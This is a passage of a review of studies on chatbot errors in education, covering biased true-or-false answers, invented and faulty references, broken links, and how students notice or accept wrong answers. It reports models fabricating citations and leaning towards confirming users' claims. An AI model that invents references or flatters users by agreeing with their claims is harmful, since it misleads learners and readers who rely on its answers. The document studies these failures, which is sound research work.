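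GPT-3.5 was wrong 23.5% of the time and GPT-5 mini 20%. Both were strongly biased towards answering "true". When a paper had not supported its hypothesis, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer only 13.6% of the time and GPT-5 mini only 16.4%.

That makes the overall accuracy less impressive than it looks. Let s be the share of hypotheses that the papers supported, and a the accuracy of GPT-5 mini on those. Then

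0.80 = s × a + (1 − s) × 0.164

Since a cannot be more than 1, s must be at least 0.76. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least 76%, about the same as GPT-3.5 and at most 4 points behind GPT-5 mini. Cicek and colleagues correct for guessing and report an "effective" accuracy of 60%, but that figure applies to a test in which half of the statements are true. With the actual mix, Cohen's kappa cannot be above about 0.23.

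Cicek and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT is predisposed to confirm users' claims. That may be so, but a model that had learned how often journals publish supported hypotheses would also answer "true" most of the time. The answer key is also imperfect, as they acknowledge, because a hypothesis that fails in one study may still be true. The result is better evidence of how a chatbot handles plausible-sounding claims than of how much it knows about marketing.

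Cicek and colleagues advise managers to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. In their own data, this would have exposed errors on only about half of the hypotheses that GPT-5 mini ever got wrong. Its answers varied across ten attempts on 13% of the hypotheses, but it was wrong all ten times on another 14%. It was right all ten times on the remaining 73%.

### Invented references and real ones with errors

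In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues asked GPT-4o for six short literature reviews, one general and one specialised for each of three psychiatric disorders. For their paper, *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), they searched for all 176 references in Google Scholar, PubMed and other databases, and checked the journal issues before classing a work as invented. Tech.co covered the research in November 2025 under the headline "ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time", which differs from what the study found.

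| Disorder | References | Invented | Real, with errors | Fully accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 68 | 4 (6%) | 23 (34%) | 41 (60%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 17 (28%) | 17 (28%) | 26 (43%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 14 (29%) | 24 (50%) | 10 (21%) |
| All | 176 | 35 (20%) | 64 (36%) | 77 (44%) |

GPT-4o invented a fifth of the references. The headline's "more than half" also includes real works with a wrong detail, most often the digital object identifier (DOI), a code that links to the publication. A student can usually find a paper despite a wrong page number, but a claim based on an invented paper has no support. A quick look at the link is not enough to tell the two kinds of error apart, because 21 of the 33 DOIs attached to invented works led to real but unrelated articles.

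The differences between disorders fit the idea that models invent more on topics where they have less training text, since depression is by far the most studied of the three. But the 176 references come from only six reviews, each written in a single run of the model, so they are weaker evidence than 176 independent cases would be.

*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Both models invented 70% of the book chapters they cited, though they cited few chapters.

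*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models without search. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers, asked the models to supply it, and collected 24,518 responses. A program looked up each title in four databases, and the researchers inspected the near matches. The models invented 55% of the references overall, from 10% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98% for the small Ministral 3B. The five models released in 2026 invented 35%. The task may be harder than most, because 50 of the passages were published with an invented reference, and for some of them there may be no real paper that fits.

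Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate partly because it declined 52% of the requests. It invented 21% of the references it did give. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom declined and invented only 13%, but it often got the details wrong. It named a real paper with a working identifier in 77% of its responses, but only 20% were correct in every detail the researchers checked. The corresponding figures were 76% and 48% for GPT-5.5, and 78% and 55% for Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate model. The usual mistake was to name the first author correctly and make up the others.

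Asking a model the same question several times exposes invented references better than it exposes wrong answers to true-or-false questions. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) examined 69,557 references from ten models without search. References that a model gave only once in three attempts matched a real work 29% of the time, compared with 89% for those it gave at least twice. An invented title is partly a product of chance, so a model is unlikely to produce the same one again, whereas a misconception or a general lean towards "true" affects every attempt.

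### References from chatbots with search

Search should solve much of this problem. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026) tested the ordinary paid version of ChatGPT in February and March 2026. ChatGPT could use search but was not required to. Five medical students asked it 70 questions about orthopaedic care and checked 2,736 references against PubMed, a database of biomedical papers.

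ChatGPT invented 7% of the references, and 49% were correct in all seven details. Every reference was fully correct in only 28 of the 350 answers. The 7% may be slightly too high, because the students counted any work missing from PubMed as invented. It is also unclear how much search contributed to these results, because the researchers did not record when ChatGPT used it and had no comparison without it.

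*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with search forced on. The researchers gave the models the title and first author or authors of 931 real papers and asked for the full reference in BibTeX, a standard format. They checked the results with automatic matching and a language model. The models got 83.6% of the individual details right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. Because the researchers supplied the titles, the test measures how well a chatbot describes a known paper rather than how often it invents one.

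Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for highly cited older ones. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as a sign that the models still rely on memory when they could search. That is probably part of the reason, but search engines also take time to index new papers. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers dropped from 60% for those published in 2025 to 35% for those from 2026, though both groups appeared after its knowledge cutoff. Using ordinary software to fetch the official record, and having the model correct its draft against it, raised the share of fully correct references to 78%.

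Search therefore seems to give students fewer invented works but many faulty details. These figures do not count cases where a real paper fails to support the claim it is cited for, so Bernstein and colleagues treat their 49% as an upper limit on the share of references a reader could rely on.

### Outdated content

None of the studies of quizzes, exam feedback, teachers' chatbots or research claims counts outdated answers separately from invented ones. Liu and colleagues use 29 codes for failures but have none for outdated content, so an answer that gave last year's deadline would presumably count as "false content". The Munich exam and the visual data analysis course cover material that changes slowly, so outdated answers would be rare there anyway.

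The closest thing to a separate count of false and outdated answers is a study of links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten chatbots with search, including two "deep research" tools that write long reports. They looked for each failed link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If they found an archived copy, the link had once worked and they counted it as stale; otherwise, it had probably never existed.

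Between 5% and 18% of the links failed, depending on the system, and 3% to 13% had probably never existed. About two-thirds of the failed links from OpenAI's deep research tool were stale, while all of those from GPT-4o's search version appeared to be invented. The archive is incomplete, so some of the "invented" links may have been real pages. The systems date from 2024 and 2025.

Even this count does not measure outdated answers, because a fact can still be true after the link supporting it stops working, and a working link can lead to last year's rules. The available evidence therefore cannot show what share of chatbots' mistakes in education comes from old information, which is a serious gap for subjects such as law, medicine and current politics.

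### Why the figures are so far apart

Averaging these rates would be meaningless because they measure different things. Comparisons within a single study are more useful because the task and scoring stay the same.

Model size makes a large difference. When Topaz and colleagues tested models of several sizes from the same developer, the smallest always found the fewest real papers. Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave a real paper with a working identifier in 2% of its responses, compared with 37% for the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Newer models are not always better. Naser found that Claude Haiku 4.5 had a higher rate of unmatched references (57%) than Haiku 3.5 (49%).

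Accuracy also varies by subject. With the same ten models and similar requests, Naser could not match 27% of the references on AI and language processing, 39% in biomedicine, 42% in climate science and 50% in structural engineering. He suggests this is because a large amount of AI research is freely available online, while much structural engineering research is in subscription journals. All ten models also did worse when he asked for recent works than when he asked for foundational ones.

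Accuracy varies from question to question, even within a subject. The four models in the course on visual data analysis answered some questions correctly 98% of the time but never answered one question correctly. In the study of research claims, ChatGPT was right on an average of 9.3 out of ten attempts for hypotheses that one thing affects another through an intermediate step, and 7.4 for hypotheses that an effect depends on circumstances.

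Access to course material usually helps a capable model, but it does not prevent all errors. GPT-5.2 made a mistake on about one question in seven when given the right slides. In Munich, GPT-4 misread tables and variables even though it had the solutions.

The definition of an error can matter as much as any of these. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched a real work, and counted everything below 80 as hallucinated. By that standard, the ten models' hallucination rates range from 11% to 57%. With a cutoff of 65, they range from 9% to 24%. Of 75 references checked that scored between the two cutoffs, 71 were real works, so the lower rates are probably closer to the share of references that the models invented. The higher rates also include many real papers with a garbled title or a wrong author.

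## What it means to accept a wrong answer

In the Munich statistics course, nearly all survey respondents rated GPT-4's feedback as useful, although some comments contained errors. The survey does not show whether students believed the faulty comments, noticed anything odd, or studied from them for the real exam. Researchers often treat these responses as one thing and call it acceptance, trust or reliance.

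### Rating, believing, not reporting and acting

Accepting a wrong answer can mean rating it as good, believing it, failing to report the error, or acting on it. These usually happen together, but each can happen alone.

A student may give a chatbot's explanation of a physics problem five stars for clarity while doubting the result, tell the teacher about the suspected error, and work out the answer by hand. Another may believe the date a chatbot gives for a treaty but rate the reply low because it rambles. That student may still leave the date out of the essay and report that the textbook has a different one, because the teacher wants to hear of every mismatch. Someone who spots an error and thinks the reply is poor may close the window without telling anyone. A student with one minute left in a quiz may submit a chatbot's answer with a note that it is badly argued and probably wrong, because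 a blank scores zero.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Trust makes people more willing to rely on a system, but so does the wish to save time or effort. Here, overreliance means acting on a wrong answer, whatever the person thinks of it.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 American adults, measured several of these separately. Participants answered eight factual questions with two options each, and saw a reply to each from a fictitious chatbot that was wrong half the time. When it gave a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, they submitted the same answer 78% of the time. Yet they rated its justification at only 2.8 out of 7, and in 65% of cases they wrote a follow-up question. When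 a wrong answer came with an explanation, the rating rose to 5.5, but agreement rose only to 83%. Measuring acceptance by ratings alone would therefore make the effect of explanations look much larger than measuring it by submitted answers.

The chatbot's influence explains only part of the 78%. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly on their own, so many participants would probably have given the wrong answer anyway. Participants also had to pick one of two options and were told not to search the web.

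Other studies use a single measure for both how users rate an answer and whether they decide to act on it. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), for example, participants could select "The AI response is already good and I'll use it".

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 real exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model labelled the replies. In 28.7% of them, users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. Biswas and Lin call the other 71.3% "accepting", meaning only that the user carried on without a visible check or challenge. A user who looked up the claim elsewhere, found it false and changed the subject would count as accepting it. The data exclude users who left without replying. The researchers also did not determine which answers were wrong, so the 71.3% is not the share of errors that users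 missed.

### Calibration and discrimination

Belief comes in degrees, so researchers often ask people how likely an answer is to be right. They can then test whether people's confidence matches the chatbot's accuracy, and whether people are more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

For the first, researchers sort N answers into groups by confidence and calculate

calibration error = Σ (nₘ/N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

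where nₘ is the number of answers in group m, confidenceₘ is the average confidence in them, and accuracyₘ is the share that are right. Zero is perfect.

For the second, they pair every right answer with every wrong one:

discrimination = (pairs in which the right answer gets more confidence + half of the ties) / all pairs

The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

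Suppose that three people judge the same five answers, of which three are right.

| Answer | Mira's confidence | Jonas's confidence | Priya's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 60% | 95% | 90% |
| 2 (right) | 60% | 95% | 90% |
| 3 (right) | 60% | 95% | 70% |
| 4 (wrong) | 60% | 85% | 90% |
| 5 (wrong) | 60% | 85% | 70% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Discrimination | 0.5 | 1 | 0.58 |

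Priya gives 90% to three answers, two of them right, and 70% to two answers, one of them right. Her calibration error is therefore

3/5 × |0.90 − 0.67| + 2/5 × |0.70 − 0.50| = 0.22

There are six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. She is more confident in the right answer in two pairs, equally confident in both answers in three, and less confident in the right answer in one. Ties count as half, so her discrimination is (2 + 1.5)/6, or 0.58.

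Mira knows exactly how often the chatbot is right but cannot tell which answers are wrong. Jonas is far too confident, but he is slightly less sure of the two wrong answers than of the right ones, so he could find both errors by checking the answers he is least sure of. A warning that chatbots make mistakes might lower Jonas's confidence to a suitable level, but it would not help Mira find an error.

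### What people think chatbots know

The probabilities a language model gives to possible answers are a form of confidence too. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares them with people's confidence in the same answers. The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's, and the discrimination gap is the corresponding difference in discrimination. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

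The researchers used three models that newer ones have since replaced. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as high school physics and world history. GPT-4o mini, a small version of GPT-4o, gave short answers to 336 trivia questions. For multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was the probability it gave to the letter it chose. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

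The 301 participants, native English speakers in the United States, each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They did not see the model's confidence. In the first experiment, 122 of them read the models' default explanations. In the second, 179 read responses in nine versions, which combined "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" with a long explanation, a short one or none.

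The table gives the results for the models, for people who read default explanations, and for people whose explanations matched the model's confidence.

| Measure | Model answering | Model itself | People, default wording | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| | PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination | GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
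| | PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With default explanations, people's discrimination was about 0.6, similar to Priya's, while the models' was 0.75 or more. So the models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached the reader. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging answers to multiple-choice questions on it.

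The calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, mainly because people were overconfident. It was only 0.02 for GPT-4o, but that model was itself badly calibrated because it was underconfident. The choice of questions probably made people look worse than they would in everyday use. The researchers included many questions the models were unsure about, so GPT-4o answered 63% of them correctly, compared with 85% of the 5,000 trivia questions they started from. Someone who expected its usual accuracy would have been overconfident. This matters less for the discrimination gap, which does not depend on the share of right answers.

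People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of how sure the model was. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. But the extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination, which measures that ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test favoured no real difference.

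Matching the wording to the model's confidence reduced the discrimination gap by 65% for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM 2 and 51% for GPT-4o. The calibration gap shrank by about 70% for GPT-3.5 and half for PaLM 2. With GPT-4o, people ended up better calibrated than the model.

These improvements come from a simulation. Participants saw a balanced mix of certainty levels, and the researchers afterwards kept only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's confidence. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give good results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, calibration error averaged 0.20 and discrimination 0.65 across all the cut-offs they tried, so slightly more than half of the improvement remained. Telling a model to sound unsure could also change the content of its explanation. One short "not sure" explanation first questioned the model's chosen answer,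 A, and then gave D as the correct answer. But a further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less certain, gave similar results.

Matched wording did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They had learned which answers to doubt but did not know better ones. Doubt is more useful to someone who can look up the answer or leave the question blank.

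Readers may well respond to length and to words like "sure" in the same way with newer models, though no one has repeated the full comparison on the leading models of late 2026. Models still overstate their confidence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested eight models on difficult questions with images, and all eight stated more confidence than their accuracy justified. Even the best calibrated, Claude Sonnet 5, was overconfident by 10 percentage points. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that newer models are not always better calibrated. Both studies measured the confidence that models state in words or numbers, whereas Steyvers and colleagues used internal probabilities.

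Even a chatbot that conveyed its confidence perfectly would give readers many wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model with a discrimination of 0.71, which it describes as typical of published results. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

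### When it is reasonable not to check

Checking takes time, so accepting an answer without a check is sometimes the sensible choice. Suppose that a check takes 3 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and that each error it catches would have cost 30 minutes later. If p is the chance that the answer is wrong, checking saves an average of

p × 0.8 × 30 = 24p minutes

If accepting a wrong answer loses the user 24 minutes, an error rate of 5% means an average loss of 1.2 minutes per unchecked answer, less than the 3 minutes the check takes. At 20%, the average loss is 4.8 minutes, so the check is worth doing. The break-even error rate is 3/24, or 12.5%, but it varies greatly with the circumstances.

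| Situation | Error rate above which checking pays |
|---|---|
| The example above | 12.5% |
| Correcting a caught error takes 10 minutes | 19% |
| The check catches only 40% of errors | 25% |
| A teacher uses the answer in a handout, and an error costs each of 30 students 30 minutes | 0.4% |

The user can also ignore the answer. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models readers who can ignore, verify or trust a scientific paper, and finds that checking is worthwhile only for papers of intermediate reliability. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. If a right answer is worth 10 minutes to the user in the first example, it makes sense to trust the chatbot at error rates below 12.5%, check its answers between 12.5% and about 44%, and ignore it above that.

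If a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, a user who sensibly decides not to check its answers will still accept a wrong one one time in twenty. Counting accepted errors therefore cannot distinguish careless users from reasonable ones. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise a related objection to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which requires people to follow an AI system when, and only when, it is right. They object that this definition mixes up how often people follow the system with how well they can tell good advice from bad.

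Suppose a student and a chatbot disagree on 100 questions, and the chatbot is right on 70 of them and the student on 30. A student who always defers gets 70 right. One who defers on 70 questions chosen at random gets only 58 right on average (49 by deferring and 9 by not), despite accepting fewer wrong answers. A student who could tell which 70 to defer on would get all 100. Advice to trust chatbots less can therefore lower accuracy if it doesn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Consistent with this, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that people who trusted chatbots more gave more accurate answers when the chatbot was right and less accurate ones when it was wrong.

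Overreliance on AI seems to be partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with suggestions from a simulated AI system. In one, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct solution earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. In another, when a highlight showed the suggested path crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. But a maze contains everything needed to check a path, whereas someone checking a factual claim has to find evidence elsewhere.

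To make the comparison properly, a user needs to know how often the chatbot is wrong on this kind of question, how much harm an error would do, how long a check takes and how many errors it catches. Most people can estimate only how long a check takes. Published error rates for educational tasks vary too widely to establish how often the chatbot is wrong, and measuring this oneself is slow. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) gives an example in which an undetected error loses the user ten hours and checking is worthwhile if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain one. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that, a user would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

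In Lijo's model, underestimating the error rate is worse than overestimating it. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, a user who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are loses up to 33.5 minutes per task, including the later effects of missed errors. A user who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses about 7 minutes to unnecessary checking. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how people search for errors, but they support caution when the error rate is unknown and mistakes have serious consequences.

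An average error rate is also less useful than knowing which answers are doubtful. In the homework example, checking every answer would waste time at an average error rate of 10%. But if a user could sort the answers into one half with a 2% error rate and another with 18%, checking each answer in the second half would take 3 minutes and save 4.3 on average. Participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues mostly lacked the ability to sort answers this way when they read default explanations.

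Users may also overestimate how many errors a check catches. If they ask the chatbot again, they will miss any error it repeats, and an old web page will seem to confirm an outdated answer.

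## How often learners notice errors, and what missed errors cost them

Students usually come across a chatbot's errors while they are working on something else, such as practice problems. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation and found that learners reported about 15% of the errors. In another study, engineering students who had to judge finished solutions rejected 92% of the wrong ones. The two groups had different tasks and probably different levels of prior knowledge.

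### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

Li and colleagues built a chatbot for introductory statistics and placed it in an online learning environment similar to Coursera's. They programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics learners were studying. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and asked the chatbot for help whenever they liked. They could check its replies in an online textbook or with a search engine.

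Participants could report a problem using a button under each reply. The researchers encouraged them more than most students are encouraged at home, telling them to use the button and offering a small bonus for doing so. Even so, participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from the university where Tiffany Li teaches.

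Participants who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning it did not assign people to groups entirely at random, and the researchers used statistical methods to estimate the errors' effect. A gap of at least 30 percentage points is hard to explain by differences between the groups alone.

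Undetected errors also lowered learners' self-efficacy, their belief that they can master the material. Someone who follows a chatbot's explanation and then gets the problem wrong may well blame themselves.

Some participants may have noticed an error without pressing the button, so 15% is a minimum for the detection rate. The practice scores give a rough idea of the maximum. Suppose that people who noticed an error did as well as the group without errors, at about 63%, and that people who missed one always got the problem wrong. If n is the share of errors that people noticed, then

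0.63 × n = 0.275, so n = 0.44

The share of errors that learners noticed would be smaller if some missed errors did no harm. It could be larger if some learners noticed an error but still did badly because they had no correct explanation to replace it. On these figures, learners probably missed at least half of the errors.

The accuracy figures describe learners who encountered an error, so they show how much an error harms learning, not how much a typical chatbot does overall. If a chatbot misled a learner on 5% of practice problems, and the learner's accuracy fell by about 35 percentage points on each of those, average accuracy would fall by less than 2 points. The loss would be concentrated in the few topics the chatbot got wrong.

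People with less experience of chatbots and people whose first language was not English were less likely to report errors. Women and people with less prior knowledge of statistics had larger drops in accuracy when they met errors. Stevens News does not list any group as having both problems, which suggests that the two are partly separate. These comparisons are less certain than the overall result because they divide 177 people into smaller groups.

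Participants gave two main reasons for not checking the chatbot's replies. Some compared the reply with what they already knew and saw no need to look further if the two didn't conflict. This is sensible for an expert, but a beginner has little knowledge to compare the reply with, and that knowledge may be wrong. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better, particularly when the topic was new to them. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on chatbot design, adds cognitive overload and a preference for short-term gains to these causes.

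Li suggests that teachers withhold chatbots until students have learned the basics, for example when they are revising for a test. This fits the results on prior knowledge, but it would deny help to the students who need it most.

### When all the feedback was wrong

*When LLMs Hallucinate*, presented at the same conference in July 2025, reports a randomised trial that seems to support the opposite conclusion. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues assigned 252 learners on an online maths platform to four groups, and all the learners worked on twelve problems. Three groups received feedback written by a language model, with errors in none, half or all of the comments, depending on the group. The fourth group received no feedback. Learners answered the same test questions before and after each lesson, and the researchers measured learning as the difference between the average scores.

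The group with fully correct feedback improved significantly, and so did the group whose feedback was always wrong. Both improved significantly more than the group without feedback.

Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners in the always-wrong group noticed the errors and spent longer on the feedback, which may have led them to think harder about the problems. Several of their results fit this explanation. This group was more confused and took longer than the group without feedback. Learners rated feedback as less accurate when more of it was wrong, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback. The explanation is also plausible because learners in earlier studies, cited in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), benefited from diagnosing errors and from a manageable amount of confusion.

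Still, the trial randomised the errors, not the time learners spent, so it cannot show that the extra time produced the gain. The group with half its feedback wrong also fits this explanation poorly, because it had errors to notice but was not among the groups with a significant gain. Errors may be harder to spot when they are mixed with correct comments. Chance could also have played a part, since each group had only about 63 people, assuming equal sizes.

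The trial's results on perceived usefulness are unclear because the summary contradicts itself. The researchers first report that the always-wrong group found its feedback more useful than the other two groups did, but later report that perceived usefulness declined as errors increased.

Other experiments make the surprising gain easier to believe. In *Math Education with Large Language Models* (2023), Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues had people practise high-school maths problems with different kinds of help, then take a test without any. People who saw incorrect explanations from a language model learned more than those who saw only the correct answers, but less than those who saw correct explanations. The incorrect explanations contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers, but they could still have shown a useful method.

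The harm therefore depends on the kind of error. If a chatbot correctly explains how to calculate an average but makes a mistake in the addition, a student can still use the method to get the next problem right. If it defines the median as the most common value, a student who believes it will keep getting median problems wrong. The statistics chatbot's errors were probably closer to the second kind, because they concerned the topics people were trying to learn.

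The results of Li and colleagues and of Steinbach and colleagues can both be true, partly because the comparisons were different. Li and colleagues compared a chatbot that made errors with one that didn't, while the gain in the maths trial was relative to no feedback. A chatbot that makes errors can be worse for learners than an accurate one and still be better than no feedback.

The two studies also measured different things. Li and colleagues looked at practice problems that learners solved with the chatbot available, so learners could copy a false statement directly into an answer. Steinbach and colleagues looked at improvement on test questions. Their learners also received feedback on problems they had worked on, so they could compare it with their own answers. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, explanations helped most when people had tried a problem first.

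Lastly, errors are easier to notice when all the feedback is wrong, because a student who sees twelve faulty comments in a row has good reason to stop believing them. Everyday chatbots are right most of the time, so a student who has had several good explanations from one has little reason to doubt the next. In this respect, the statistics study is probably the better guide to what happens when students use chatbots.

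### Engineering students who had to judge solutions

*Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026), published by the American Society for Engineering Education (ASEE), asked students only to decide whether an answer was right. The paper first measures how often OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was wrong on two standard multiple-choice tests of basic physics. The researchers submitted each question as a screenshot 100 times and required the model to reply with a single letter.

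| Subject | Questions | Wrong answers | Questions always right | Questions never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | 20 | 24% | 11 | 3 |
| Electricity and magnetism | 26 | 43% | 11 | 2 |

On two of the mechanics questions, the model chose the same wrong option all 100 times, so asking again would not have helped a student notice the error. These error rates may overstate the problem for students who type their questions. The mechanics questions come from the Force Concept Inventory, and *Unreflected Acceptance* (Krupp, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2023 test in which ChatGPT answered 28 of its 30 questions correctly. The model that made these errors is much newer and should not do worse, so the screenshots or the one-letter replies probably lowered its score.

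Deutsch and Oca then showed 38 engineering students four of GPT-5.1's solutions, each with a short explanation. The students had taken or were taking mechanics or electromagnetism. They marked each solution correct or incorrect without using AI tools, and rated their confidence on a three-point scale.

| GPT-5.1's solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
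| Electromagnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics, right | 34 | 4 |
| Electromagnetism, right | 26 | 12 |

The students rejected 70 of the 76 wrong solutions they saw (92%) and 16 of the 76 right ones (21%). They were therefore more accurate on the wrong solutions, although the paper states the opposite at one point and concludes that students "do not reliably detect" hallucinations. The 92% detection rate is high, but it comes from only two questions and 38 students.

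Rejecting right answers also hurts learners, and the problem grows as chatbots improve. Half of the solutions in the survey were wrong. If only 10 of every 100 were wrong, students with the same rejection rates would reject 9 of the wrong ones and 19 of the 90 right ones, so about two-thirds of their rejections would be mistaken.

Most students were highly confident whether or not their judgement was correct. Students accepted wrong solutions six times, several of them with high confidence. Those who felt more able to detect hallucinations tended to score slightly worse overall (a correlation of −0.30), though chance could explain this.

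Students who used AI more often also scored worse, with a correlation of −0.36 that is less likely to be due to chance. The score counts all four judgements, though, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of correct solutions. Students accepted wrong solutions only six times, which is too few to show whether frequent users are more likely to do so.

### Physics students

Students did much worse when they had to solve hard problems and judge a chatbot at the same time. Krupp and colleagues gave 27 students with a physics background access to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and 12 others access to Google. Each group had 30 minutes to work on four problems adapted from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for school students. The researchers had checked that ChatGPT could not solve the problems directly.

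The students with ChatGPT scored an average of 1.0 out of 12 points, and those with Google scored 1.8. The difference was statistically significant, but both scores are very low, and most of the Google group took part online while the ChatGPT group attended in person. About 62% of the ChatGPT group's final answers came straight from the chatbot. These students pasted the problem in 42% of the time, whereas only 4% of the Google group's searches were copied text.

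Students could mark each reply as good, neutral or bad. Krupp and colleagues report that students marked 57% of the wrong replies as good, but this figure cannot cover every wrong reply. Physicists judged only about 22% of the replies correct, so if students had approved 57% of the wrong replies and 91% of the correct ones, as reported, they would have approved 64% of all replies. They actually approved 47%. The numbers fit if the 57% excludes replies that students marked as neutral. In that case, students approved a little over a third of all the wrong replies and marked the rest as neutral or bad.

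In another early study, students found it easier to spot faults when they had a correct answer for comparison. Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023), in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, analysed ratings from 97 students, most in their first semester. For each of three questions, the students saw three faulty ChatGPT answers and a correct one written by the researchers, all attributed to ChatGPT.

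The students rated the correct answers as the most accurate, and on the two easier questions the gap was wider among those who expected to do well on the question themselves. The hardest question asked why scraps of paper gather in the middle of a glass of water after someone stirs it. On that question, students rated one faulty answer almost as accurate as the correct one, and those who rated their own knowledge highly were no better at telling the correct answer from the others. Chatbot users normally see one answer at a time, so these ratings probably overstate students' ability to notice errors.

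Suárez and González (2026), in *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, found that trainee physics teachers in Uruguay were reluctant to accept AI answers even when they were correct. The trainees first tried to calculate the electric field of a charged rod, then read correct solutions written by AI. None of them accepted a solution after a first reading. Those who had solved at least part of the problem could check a solution against the physics. Others did not accept the solutions because they could not follow the mathematics. This caution protects students from false answers but also keeps them from using correct ones.

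Outside such exercises, students meet wrong advice less often. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) examined 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT for a quiz. In 13 of them, students followed incorrect advice and got the question wrong, and in 9 they ignored incorrect advice and got the question right. In another 46, they ignored correct advice and got the question wrong. ChatGPT appears to have been right far more often than wrong, so students had many more chances to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. This may explain why 46 is larger than 13, a difference the paper takes as a sign that students did not rely on ChatGPT too much. In the 22 cases of incorrect advice counted above, students followed it more often than they ignored it.

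### School pupils

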